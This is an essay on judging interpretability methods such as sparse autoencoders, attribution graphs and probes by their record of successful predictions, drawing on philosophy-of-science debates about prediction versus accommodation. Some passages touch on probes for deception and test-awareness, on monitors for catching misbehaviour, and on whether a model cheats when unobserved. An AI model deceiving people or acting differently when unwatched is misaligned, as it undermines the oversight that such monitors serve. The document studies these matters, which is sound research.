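# Judging interpretability methods by their record of predictions

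## Interpretability methods and two ways to judge them

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from what happens inside it. The models are mostly large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called weights, until it predicts text well, and nobody writes the network's rules or decides what any one weight is for. Researchers can read every number in the network while it runs, but the numbers alone don't explain its behaviour in terms a person can follow. An interpretability method is a procedure for turning a model's weights or internal activity into claims about how the model works.

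Labs tend to publish such claims one at a time, with an example such as a diagram of how a model adds two numbers or a component that responds to a famous bridge. The example looks convincing, but it doesn't show whether the same method would give a true answer the next time someone used it, which is harder to establish.

### Activations and features

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that update them. The model's activations are the numbers at a given point in the stack for a given input. A new prompt changes the activations but not the model's weights. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation for each token.

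Many neurons respond to several things with no obvious connection, although researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes one proposed cause, superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons, where 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A feature is such a pattern, ideally one that a person can name.

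### What the three methods compute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on a model's activations. It takes in one list of activations, *x*, and computes a much longer list, *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then approximately rebuilds *x* from *f*. The longer list is *f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the rebuilt list is *x̂* = *Df* + *c*. Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to shrink the sum of the rebuilding error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², and a penalty that grows with the total activity in *f*. The penalty keeps *f* sparse. Each entry in *f* is the activity of one feature, and the full set of features is called the dictionary. A layer of 512 neurons can yield a dictionary of more than 4,000 features.

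This arithmetic doesn't give a feature a meaning, so a person or another language model reads passages on which the feature is active and writes a label. A claim such as "this feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge" therefore rests partly on computation and partly on an interpretation of examples. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that they found features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo* close to it.

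An attribution graph covers one prompt. To build one in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a stand-in for the model's MLPs, the blocks that do much of the computing within each layer. The stand-in, a relative of the SAE, uses sparse features to approximate the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. The approximation is rough. For an 18-layer model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back the stand-in's errors on that prompt and freeze the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, each equal to the earlier node's activity times a weight. These contributions are the arrows of the graph. An algorithm prunes the weaker nodes and arrows,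 and the researchers sort the rest into labelled boxes, largely by hand.

The graph for the prompt "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has several parallel paths. Some estimate the rough size of the sum, and another computes only its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Their results combine to give 95. This is a claim about mechanism, that these features produced the answer by interacting in this way.

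A probe is much simpler. Researchers choose a property in advance, collect activations from cases with and without it, and train a classifier on them. In the usual linear version, the classifier is a direction in the space of activations. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a three-neuron model whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] when the text is about cats, and treats that list as the "cat direction". The probe scores a new list of activations by multiplying each entry by the matching entry in the direction and adding the results. A list of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores about 0.67 and [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08, so with a cut-off of 0.4 the probe classifies the first as cat and the second as something else. In practice, researchers probe for properties such as deception or awareness of being tested. Anthropic's researchers built a probe for that awareness in their model Claude Mythos and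 estimated its frequency at 8% to 17% across their experiments. A successful probe shows that someone can read the property from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

### Inspecting an explanation, or counting predictions

One way to judge any of these methods is by whether a finished explanation is convincing, for example whether the label fits the passages or the arrows add up to a sensible story. Readers judge most published examples this way. The check is reasonable, since an explanation that makes no sense is a bad sign, but two incompatible explanations can both pass it.

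A well-known neuron in an early image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers took it as proof that networks lump unrelated concepts together. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire, who had helped to spread that view, looked at the same images again and concluded that the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. Both readings persuaded well-informed people. To choose between them, researchers have to test what each implies about pictures that nobody has yet checked. If Cammarata is right, the neuron should respond to pool tables but not to snail shells, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it behaves this way.

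The other way of judging a method starts from questions of this kind and keeps count. It asks how often the method's claims about unseen behaviour come true, across all the claims and not just the memorable ones. (On the reliability reading, a position in the philosophy of science, this is the main reason successful predictions matter at all: they are evidence that whatever produced them can be relied on.)

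Some interpretability researchers have reached a similar view out of practical frustration. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) lists typical claims from the field, such as "this head is an induction head" (a component that continues repeated patterns), and argues that a sceptic cannot tell from any single claim whether it describes a real mechanism or a story fitted to noise. It proposes setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks that claims concern a stable unit, that interventions on that unit have predictable effects, and that the criteria for success or failure be clear. It concludes that many current mechanistic interpretations do not meet this standard.

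Counting a method's predictions requires distinguishing prediction from accommodation. A prediction is a claim about evidence that wasn't used to form the explanation behind the claim, even if that evidence is years old. Accommodation is fitting an explanation to evidence already in hand.

The addition graph shows how easily prediction and accommodation can be confused. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. They noted that keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to itself to get the last digit would give 98. By the same rule, reversing the features for the final 9 in 59 should give 92, because 6 and 6 make 12. The model answered 91, and the researchers warned readers against taking such numerology too seriously. If they had the rule before either test, it has one hit and one miss. If they thought of it after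 seeing the 98, that result is accommodation, and the rule has no hits from one attempt. The graph did better on a less precise claim, that disturbing the last-digit route would leave the size route mostly intact. The team describes its interventions overall as "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, which is an honest summary but can't be converted into a success rate.

Some of the agreement between a graph and its model is accommodation that the method guarantees. The researchers add the stand-in's errors back in, so the corrected version matches the original's output exactly on the prompt under study, and would do so even if the two computed it differently. Ameisen and colleagues make this point, and it is why they run interventions.

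### Three things to predict

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many smaller groups. It treats explanations as hypotheses and evaluates them by whether they make good predictions. These predictions can be about quite different things, and success with one kind is little evidence of success with the others.

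The most modest prediction is about when a feature will be active. If a feature means "God", it should be active on text about God and inactive elsewhere. Labels have often failed this test on closer inspection. Astral Codex Ten explains that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

A bolder kind of prediction is about what will happen when someone changes an activation inside the model. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature added to its internal representation of every word. As predicted, the chatbot worked the bridge into its answers whatever the question (Lee 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). Other predictions have failed. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes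 a model that tracks the position of a simulated car. If the model stored position along a straight line, nudging its activations along that line should move the car smoothly from one place to another. Instead the output became nonsensical partway, and on some paths the car jumped to a different location. In the small models studied in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a popular shortcut for estimating the effects of interventions gave estimates late in training that ran opposite to the effects the researchers measured.

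The third thing a method can predict is how the model will behave on a new input when nobody intervenes on its internals. This report is mainly concerned with this kind of prediction, because it is what people outside the field want. They want to know, for example, whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will also refuse it in Welsh, or whether it will cheat on a task when it has no sign that anyone is watching. The question has become more pressing as the methods move into use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has turned from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards present-day safety work, including catching misbehaviour in training and deployment. To be useful for this, a monitor has to work on inputs that no researcher has looked at.

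Getting from the first two kinds of prediction to the third takes extra assumptions. A feature that responds to deception with perfect accuracy may be tracking deception as a topic, in which case it will also activate on a plot summary of *Othello* and won't show whether the model is about to lie. An attribution graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. A new prompt produces new attention patterns, so a graph that is correct for one prompt does not by itself establish what the model will do on another.

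### Why a gallery leaves the failure rate unknown

Readers can't tell from showpieces how often a method fails. Suppose a team runs its method on 200 prompts and publishes the twelve clearest explanations. The other 188 may also have succeeded, in which case the method never failed, or they may all have been unreadable, in which case it failed 94% of the time. The published examples would be the same either way. The base rate of failure is how often a method fails across a defined set of attempts, and readers can't estimate it from selected successes, however many the team publishes.

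The twelve showpieces have not passed any test yet, either. Suppose the team uses each one to make five predictions about how the model will respond to new prompts, and 42 of the 60 come true, a hit rate of 70%. Whether that is good depends on the baseline, which is the score someone could reach on the same 60 predictions without the interpretability method. If a colleague who has only read the model's past answers gets 39 right, studying the internals has added just three correct predictions. If the colleague gets 20, the method has found something that the model's outputs alone did not reveal.

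Some studies give a denominator. Anthropic's researchers have given one for attribution graphs, and Cammarata has given one for neurons. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools and a random sample of 500, he now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, the figure was near 90%, though this counts neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) rather than whole neurons. The commentary *I Can See Everything* cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

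A random sample is better evidence than a gallery, because nobody chose the neurons for looking interpretable. But the percentage counts neurons for which an analyst found a satisfactory description, so it still depends on inspection. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the published examples still look mixed to him. He also doubts that such descriptions can be complete, because a neuron that responds to pointed objects might do something else when it fires alongside another neuron. Settling either objection would require counting how often the descriptions lead to correct predictions about text the analyst had not read.

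## Why successful predictions are evidence about the method

Counting a method's correct predictions makes sense only if a correct prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit to known facts. Philosophers have debated this since the nineteenth century. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, introduces the question with two financial advisers who each give a detailed explanation, consistent with the prices, of why certain investments rose and fell over the past five years. One adviser gave his explanation before the five years began, and the other gave hers after they ended. Many people would say there is reason to prefer the first adviser. They are right according to predictivism, the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when someone fitted the theory to it.

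John Stuart Mill disagreed, writing that fulfilled predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should not make much of them (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). The reasoning behind this kind of doubt is that the probability of a theory given some evidence depends on what the theory claims and what the evidence is, and neither changes with when someone thought of the theory.

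Herbert Simon answered this in 1955. The evidence includes both the prices and the fact that one adviser predicted them, and learning that fact can change the probability of that adviser's theory, as learning any other fact can. Simon showed that prediction could matter, but not why it would. On the reliability reading, it matters because successful predictions are evidence that their source is reliable.

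### Two subjects and a hundred coin tosses

The standard example of this idea comes from Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). An experimenter tosses an ordinary-looking coin 99 times while a subject writes down the results, which look random. The experimenter then asks for the outcomes of the first 100 tosses. The subject reads back the 99 results and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads.

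A second subject writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the experimenter starts. The first 99 match the results, and the prediction for the hundredth is heads.

Both subjects have now made a claim about all 100 tosses, and the same 99 results agree with each claim. Yet the people Maher consulted put the chance of heads on the last toss at about one half in the first case and close to one in the second. They reasoned that the first subject is probably guessing about the last toss, whereas the second must have some reliable way of predicting the coin. Anyone can copy out a list, so the first subject's 99 matches are not evidence of skill.

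The second subject could in principle be a lucky guesser, but the chance of guessing 99 fair tosses is (1/2)^99, or less than two in 10^30. Suppose you think that only one person in a billion can foresee coin tosses by any means, rigging the coin included. After 99 matches you should still favour skill over luck by more than 10^20 to one. (The gap between the two subjects depends on the tosses looking random. Marc Lange later pointed out that it all but vanishes if they strictly alternate between tails and heads.)

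### The inequality and its proof

Maher's proof works with hypotheses in general. Let *H* be a hypothesis that entails some evidence *E*, and let *G* be the fact that a certain method generated *H*. Let *O* be the proposition that the method had the truth about *E* as an input. The first subject's method had the 99 tosses as input, so *O* is true there, and it is false for the second subject. Predictivism then becomes an inequality:

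*P*(*H* | *G*, *E*, not *O*) > *P*(*H* | *G*, *E*, *O*)

The left side is the probability of the hypothesis when the method predicted the evidence, and the right side is its probability when the method accommodated the evidence.

Maher's argument depends on *R*, the proposition that the method is completely reliable, so that every hypothesis it generates is true. To keep the mathematics simple, Maher allows only one alternative, that the method is random and its hypotheses are true no more often than hypotheses picked by chance.

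He first proves that *R* is more probable after a prediction than after an accommodation. If the method had *E* as an input, its output was bound to fit *E* whether the method is reliable or random, so the fit doesn't favour either. If the method did not have *E*, a reliable method that made a prediction about *E* was bound to be right, while a random one might have been wrong, so the fit favours *R*.

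The second half carries this over to the hypothesis. Write *r* for the probability of *R* at this point, and *d* for the probability that *H* is true if the method is random. In the coin case *d* is one half, because a guesser still has an even chance on the last toss. The probability of *H* is then

*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*

which grows with *r* as long as *d* is below one. Prediction raises *r* more than accommodation does, so it raises the probability of *H* more too.

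### What the proof takes for granted

Maher states the assumptions he needs and describes situations in which they fail. In most of these situations, a run of correct predictions can mislead.

The proof requires some doubt about the method. If you already know that the method is completely reliable, you can believe *H* whether or not the method had seen *E*. If you know that it is random, its successes were luck. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) illustrates the second case with a hypothesis produced by a purely random process, where a successful prediction is no sign of reliability. *H* must also make claims beyond *E* that a random method could get wrong even if it got *E* right. If the two subjects had said nothing about the hundredth toss, there would be no remaining claim to be more or less confident about.

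Another group of assumptions ensures that *O* alone is not evidence about the last toss or the subject's reliability. Maher imagines an experimenter who tosses the coin 100 times in advance and looks at the last result. If it is heads, she always shows the subject the first 99 tosses, and if it is tails, she always gives the subject a blank sheet. Anyone who knows this can work out the last toss from the choice of experiment. Because the second subject got the blank sheet, there would be strong evidence that the hundredth prediction, heads, is wrong, despite the 99 correct ones. The choice of experiment must also not reveal anything about the subject's reliability, which it would if the experimenter gave the blank sheet only to people she knew were guessing.

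The least obvious assumption is about the choice of *H* from the hypotheses that fit *E*. That choice must favour reliability over randomness by the same factor whether or not the method had *E* as an input. Maher's counterexample is a guesser who applies one fixed sequence to the tosses he has not seen. The sequence has tails in first place and heads in hundredth. If he has seen no tosses, he predicts heads for the hundredth. If he has seen 99, he starts the sequence at the hundredth toss and predicts tails. So when a subject who has seen 99 tosses predicts heads for the hundredth, we learn that he is probably not this guesser, and accommodation can be better evidence of reliability than prediction.

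The argument needs two more assumptions. First, a random method must have had some chance of getting *E* wrong. Someone who always calls heads is certain to be right when *E* is a toss that landed heads, even though he has no insight into the fair coin. Second, when the method has not been given *E*, a reliable method must be at least as likely as a random one to make a prediction about it. Otherwise, making a prediction could itself be evidence that the method is random, and the prediction's success might not outweigh that evidence.

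Maher's other assumptions are simplifications. He treats the evidence as certain, although real data contain errors, and he assumes that a method given *E* as input always produces something that fits *E*. He also assumes that a method is either perfect or random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1990 paper replaces this assumption with a continuous range of degrees of reliability, and the predictivist result still follows.

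Maher's account shows where predictivism fails, which earlier supporters seem not to have noticed. He counts this as a merit, and that seems right, because prediction does not always beat accommodation, and critics can check any particular track record against his conditions.

### How quickly confidence grows

The all-or-nothing version leads to a short formula. Let *p* be the probability, before any test, that the method is reliable. Let *q* be the chance that an unreliable method gets a given prediction right by luck, and suppose that its lucky hits are independent of one another. A run of *n* straight hits can then come about through reliability, with probability *p*, or through luck, with probability (1 − *p*)*q*^*n*. The probability that the method is reliable, given the run, is the first as a share of the two together:

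*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*^*n*)

Suppose you think a method has a 5% chance of being reliable, a reliable method always predicts correctly, and a guesser gets each prediction right half the time. A guesser would get ten predictions in a row right with probability 1/1024, so the probability that the method is unreliable but gets all ten right by luck is 0.95/1024, or about 0.0009. By Bayes' theorem, ten correct predictions raise the probability that the method is reliable from 5% to 0.05/0.0509, or about 98%.

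Now suppose that all ten facts were available before the method produced its explanation. An unreliable method would also have fitted them, since fitting them was the task. In the formula, *q* is then 1, so *q*^*n* is 1 for any *n*, and the result is *p*/(*p* + 1 − *p*), which equals *p*. The ten accommodated facts therefore leave the probability at 5%.

The method's next prediction, if it is as difficult as the earlier ones, has a probability of about 0.99 of being correct after ten successful predictions, but only 0.525 after ten accommodations.

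Accommodation is the extreme case of an easy test. The table shows the probability that a method is reliable after a run of successful predictions of varying difficulty, starting from 5% in each case.

| Straight hits | Lucky 1 time in 10 | Lucky 1 time in 2 | Lucky 9 times in 10 | Accommodated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 5 | above 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
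| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Three correct predictions that a guesser would get right one time in ten are about as strong evidence for a method as ten that a guesser would get right half the time. If a guesser would be right nine times in ten, the method would need 66 correct predictions in a row to provide the same evidence. A count of successes is therefore nearly meaningless without some idea of *q*, the chance that a guesser would be right.

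The result also depends on the starting point. After ten even-odds hits, a sceptic who initially gave the method one chance in a thousand will be at about 51%, while the more generous judge will be at 98%. It is also easy to overestimate how independent the predictions are. If all ten follow from one guess, a guesser needs to be lucky only once, so the run is little more evidence than a single hit.

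A completely reliable method never makes a wrong prediction, so a single failure would bring the probability of *R* to zero under this formula. Real methods sometimes fail, so scoring them requires the version of the formula that allows degrees of reliability.

### Mendeleev's missing elements

Maher's historical example is the periodic table. By the middle of the nineteenth century, chemists knew more than 60 elements and had measured many of their properties but found little order in them. Dmitri Mendeleev noticed that when he arranged the elements by atomic weight, their properties recurred at intervals. In 1871 he asserted that three of the gaps in this pattern belonged to undiscovered elements, which he named eka-aluminium, eka-boron and eka-silicon, and he described their properties in detail.

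Chemists were sceptical of Mendeleev's predictions until Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, which matched the description of eka-aluminium. A few years later Lars Fredrik Nilson discovered scandium, which matched eka-boron. By then chemists expected the third predicted element, eka-silicon, to be found too. The Royal Society awarded Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, four years before Clemens Winkler discovered that element, germanium.

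Maher argues that the amount of evidence can't account for this change of attitude. The 1871 table rested on 62 elements, and gallium and scandium brought the number only to 64, an increase that should hardly affect anyone's opinion of eka-silicon. He thinks attitudes changed because the method had gained credibility. Chemists had previously regarded the search for numerical patterns among the elements as no better than chance. When John Newlands presented a "Law of Octaves" to the Chemical Society in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried arranging the elements alphabetically. After Mendeleev's successes, scientists took looking for such patterns seriously, and particle physicists later used the approach too.

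Historians and philosophers disagree about whether chemists reasoned this way. Stephen Brush, a historian of science, found that late nineteenth-century textbooks mentioned the periodic table more often as its predictions came true. His finding has some weight because in several other episodes, including the acceptance of general relativity, he concluded that the novelty of the evidence made no special difference.

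*Prediction and the Periodic Table* (Scerri and Worrall, 2001), however, found little support for the standard story. It pointed out that the Davy Medal citation does not mention the predictions, and neither do many of the textbooks Brush surveyed. Barnes replied that people do not always state the reasons that move them. Clark Glymour, reviewing Barnes's book *The Paradox of Predictivism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, called this reply glib and suggested checking whether the Royal Society mentioned predictions when it gave the medal for other work that had made successful predictions.

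The table's appeal may have differed by country. Kragh (2011), in *The Periodic Table in a National Context*, concluded that in Denmark it came mainly from the predictions of new elements. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, judge that it remains unclear whether the new elements persuaded chemists in general more than the table's fit to familiar chemistry did. The dispute weakens Maher's claim that scientific practice agrees with predictivism. It doesn't affect his proof, which is about what the evidence supports rather than what people in 1880 found persuasive.

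The familiar story also leaves out the failures. Oxford University Press (2014) notes on its blog that Mendeleev predicted more than ten elements and that some of the predictions were wrong. It describes the three famous successes as lucky guesses, and luck is the alternative to reliability in the formula. Three detailed successes in three predictions would be hard to attribute to luck, but three in a dozen are weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how specific each prediction was.

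Even Mendeleev's successful predictions may have been easier to make than they look. Akeroyd (2010), in *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions*, presents evidence that de Boisbaudran and another chemist, Per Teodor Cleve, had foreseen the possible existence of gallium and scandium using an older scheme that grouped elements in threes. If so, a chemist could have expected the two elements without Mendeleev's table, though perhaps not their properties in such detail. The table then deserves credit only for what it added to the older scheme.

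### White's archer

In 2003 Roger White reached a similar conclusion by asking what needs explaining when a theory fits the data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument begins with the point that whether a theory entails a fact is a matter of logic. The theory would entail the fact whoever proposed it and for whatever reason, so the theorist's intentions cannot explain the entailment. People often miss this when they reason that if a theorist built her theory to fit the data, that explains the fit, and that otherwise only the theory's truth can explain it.

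We need to explain why this theorist, out of all the theories she could have picked, chose one that entails the fact. She may have designed it to entail the fact. Or her choice may have been reliably aimed at the truth, by which White means roughly that the process that led her to the theory had a good chance of leading her to a true one.

If a theorist designed her theory to fit the facts, we learn nothing from the fit about how reliably she arrives at true theories, because the theory would fit either way. If she didn't design it to fit, the fit is evidence that she is reliable. A reliable theorist tends to produce theories that fit the facts, including facts she has never seen, while an unreliable one would need luck. Her reliability, in turn, makes the rest of the theory more likely to be true.

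White compares the theorist to an archer shooting at a wall. A small dot on the wall represents the true theory, and a wide circle around the dot contains every theory compatible with the data. If the archer aims only for the circle and hits it, she has not shown that she could hit the dot. But if she aims for the dot, and we can see only that the arrow landed inside the circle, we have some reason to think she shoots well and so some reason to think she hit the dot. This reason is stronger when the circle is smaller. The circle's share of the wall corresponds to *q* in the formula.

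This is close to Maher's argument, but White makes a stronger claim. Most philosophers who give prediction any weight are "weak" predictivists, who treat it only as a sign of some other good quality in the theory or its source. An evaluator who could examine that quality directly would no longer need to know what the theory had predicted. White thinks weak predictivism is uncontroversial, and he defends a strong version on which prediction would keep its advantage even for an evaluator with full information.

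His reason is that information about the theory and the evidence isn't enough to settle how reliable the theorist was. How likely the theorist was to arrive at the truth depends partly on whether the accepted principles for weighing evidence are good, whether the instruments are accurate, and whether people's senses are dependable in the circumstances. Even a scientist who knows everything relevant that her community knows can't be fully sure of these things. She therefore remains somewhat unsure how reliable the theorist was, and a successful prediction can still reduce her doubt.

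The argument works, but its "full information" is incomplete, because White's observer knows all the evidence but not how trustworthy the tools behind it are. Someone who also knew that would learn nothing more about the theorist's aim from a successful prediction. Douglas and Magnus take a more practical approach, conceding that predictivism looks weak to someone with perfect information but replying that no scientist has ever had it.

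### Barnes on endorsement

In a 2005 article and his 2008 book, Eric Barnes argues that Maher and White are wrong to focus on how somebody constructed a theory. He thinks the basis on which somebody endorses it matters instead.

For Barnes, endorsing a theory means publicly stating a probability for it that is at least as high as the evaluator's own, and high enough for later success to reflect well on the endorser. A consequence of the theory counts as predicted if the endorser's evidence does not include observations of that consequence. The theory can come from any source. In his main thought experiment it is randomly generated, so no one's skill at building theories is involved.

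An evaluator, Eva, considers two scenarios. In one she meets Peter, who endorses the theory *T* without relying on having observed one of its consequences, *N*. In the other she meets Alex, who has observed *N* and endorses *T* partly for that reason. Eva trusts both of them to reason well from what they know.

Peter's endorsement gives Eva some evidence before anyone checks *N*, because he must have reasons for believing *T*. These are presumably background beliefs that she lacks or holds less firmly. When *N* turns out to be true, this supports Peter's background beliefs, which in turn support *T*. *N* cannot confirm Alex's other beliefs in the same way, because it was already part of his grounds. Barnes works this out with probabilities in two versions. In the first, Peter and Alex agree on how strongly *N* bears on *T* but end up with different levels of confidence. In the second, they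 reach the same confidence but disagree about how strongly *N* bears on *T*. In both versions, Eva ends up more confident of *T* in Peter's case than in Alex's.

One advantage of the account is that it allows for degrees of prediction. Someone who gives a theory a probability of 0.95 has predicted its consequences more strongly than someone who gives it 0.6, and gains more when they come true. The account also preserves the traditional separation between how people discover a theory and what justifies it. Maher draws the opposite conclusion from his own proof, that if success shows a way of discovering hypotheses is reliable, then how someone discovered a hypothesis is relevant to whether we should believe it.

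Glymour objects to the first step in Eva's reasoning. Peter may simply be more inclined to believe *T* than she is, without having any hidden evidence, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay describes the history of science as a history of endorsements that look premature in retrospect. This is a strong objection to giving weight to a bare endorsement, but it is weaker when the endorser has a record to check. An enthusiast who endorses everything will have many failures on record, so someone whose endorsements repeatedly prove correct probably has grounds beyond enthusiasm.

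### Crediting the method or the researcher

These accounts differ on what a successful prediction is evidence about. For Maher it is a method, though in the coin example the method is just "the subject's method of predicting coin tosses", which nobody could separate from the subject. For White it is the theorist's aim, which depends partly on instruments that other people could use. For Barnes it is the predictor's general credibility.

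It may hardly matter to someone deciding whether to believe the theory if its predictions succeeded because of the method or because of the person using it. *Miracles, Trust, and Ennui in Barnes' Predictivism* describes reliable methods as the flipside of roughly true background theories, so a good method and a well-informed user may be two descriptions of the same success. The difference does matter to the next person who wants to use the method, because a procedure can be easier to pass on than judgement. Newlands also looked for patterns among the elements. If Mendeleev succeeded because he knew more chemistry, his record is a poor guide to how well looking for patterns will work for others.

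A long run of correct predictions by one researcher can't show whether the procedure or the researcher is responsible. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a procedure is completely reliable whoever uses it and, independently, a 5% chance that a given researcher would always be right whatever procedure they used. If neither is true, each prediction has an even chance of being correct. The researcher now uses the procedure and makes ten correct predictions in a row. Luck is very unlikely to explain this, but the probability that the procedure is reliable has risen only to about 51%, because a researcher who is always right would have had the same run without a reliable procedure.

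If five researchers use the procedure and make two correct predictions each, the total is again ten out of ten, but explaining it without crediting the procedure would require each of the five to have been gifted or lucky. The probability that the procedure is reliable is then about 96%.

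## Whether the record or the explanation itself should count

The reliability reading judges an explanation partly by the method that produced it. Several philosophers consider this unnecessarily indirect, since anyone deciding whether to believe an explanation can usually examine it and the evidence for it. If they are right, a method's record matters only until someone has examined the explanation closely enough.

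### A coin that alternates

Marc Lange's 2001 example of an alternating coin is an awkward case for the reliability reading. One subject predicts 99 tosses, which strictly alternate between heads and tails, and another reads the same results off a list. There is little or no reason to trust the first subject more about the hundredth toss, even though the first has a remarkable record of predictions and the second has none.

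Lange's diagnosis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, uses Nelson Goodman's notion of an arbitrary conjunction. This is a string of claims in which learning that one is true gives no reason to believe the others, such as "the sun is made of helium, 3 August 2017 falls on a Thursday, and 17 is a prime number". A random-looking list of tosses seems to be a string of this kind, so learning that 99 entries are correct gives us no reason to believe the hundredth. When somebody predicts all 99, we start to suspect that something we haven't noticed connects the entries. If the tosses alternate, we can already see what connects them, so the successful prediction gives us no new evidence of a connection.

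Maher's own formula, *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*, gives the same result. Suppose that 99 alternating tosses make the next one 99% likely to alternate, whoever predicts it. Then *d*, the chance that a random method is right, is 0.99 instead of 0.5. Raising *r*, the probability that the method is reliable, from 0.05 to 0.98 increases the probability of the hypothesis only from 0.9905 to 0.9998, so the record adds almost nothing, though it isn't misleading.

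John Worrall, another philosopher of science, objects that whether people see a conjunction as arbitrary always depends on the theory they have in mind. A table of the positions of Mars looks haphazard to anyone who doesn't know Kepler's laws. The cat-and-car neuron also looked haphazard until Cammarata proposed that it detects pointed outlines. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, finds Worrall's objection compelling and adds a dilemma. If scientists can reliably see whether a hypothesis hangs together, they don't need to know what it predicted. If they can't, they need some information about how the hypothesis came about, which Lange hoped to do without.

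### Reasons the predictor already had

John Maynard Keynes had a simpler explanation. "The peculiar virtue of prediction or predesignation is altogether imaginary," he wrote in 1921. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some independent reason for it, while people who build one to fit the data may have no reason beyond the fit. The first hypothesis is then better supported because of that independent reason, not because it was proposed earlier.

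Colin Howson put a version of this into probabilities. Two rival frameworks might each start with a probability of 0.3. The first entails the evidence without adjustment. The second contains an adjustable quantity with ten equally likely values, only one of which fits the evidence, so the fitted version of the second framework starts at 0.03. Both the first framework and this fitted version fit the evidence perfectly, so the first is still ten times as probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, Howson applied this to the orbit of Mercury. General relativity accounts for the orbit without adjustment, whereas Newton's theory needs a sun that is flattened by just the right amount.

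The arithmetic is correct, and a defender of the reliability reading can accept it. Keynes's explanation works for an evaluator who knows what the predictor's other reasons were. An outsider who hears only that ten predictions came true has to use those successes to judge whether the predictor had good grounds or was guessing. Keynes and Howson also wrote these passages before philosophers had separated weak predictivism from strong, and it isn't clear that they would have rejected the weak version.

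Howson and Allan Franklin objected to Maher's account in 1991, arguing that talk of the chance that a particular attempt at theorising will produce a true theory stretches the notion of chance to "quite impossible lengths". This is a fair complaint about a single event, such as Einstein's discovery of general relativity. It has less force against a procedure that researchers can run on 500 randomly chosen features, because the share of correct predictions is then an ordinary frequency.

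### Whether the explanation needed the evidence

Worrall's own view is that a theory gains support from evidence that wasn't needed to construct it. Many theories have free parameters, quantities that the core idea leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can work it out from the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. On Worrall's account, those fringes support a particular wavelength, assuming that light is a wave, but they don't support that assumption. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for a single slit, the result supports the wave theory itself.

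Philip Gosse's defence of the belief that the Earth is very young is an extreme case. He argued that the Earth came into being with the fossils already in the ground. Any fossil would fit this theory, so none supports it. Worrall does not, however, think it matters how old the evidence is. Astronomers had known for centuries that planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Copernicus's theory still deserves credit for explaining this, because observers on a moving Earth must see it whenever the Earth overtakes another planet. Ptolemy's theory had to add extra circles to each planet's path to get the same effect.

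The errors that researchers add back to an attribution graph act like free parameters, so on Worrall's account the match they guarantee can't support the graph. An intervention is more like the single-slit experiment, and its result can support the graph if nobody adjusts the graph after seeing it.

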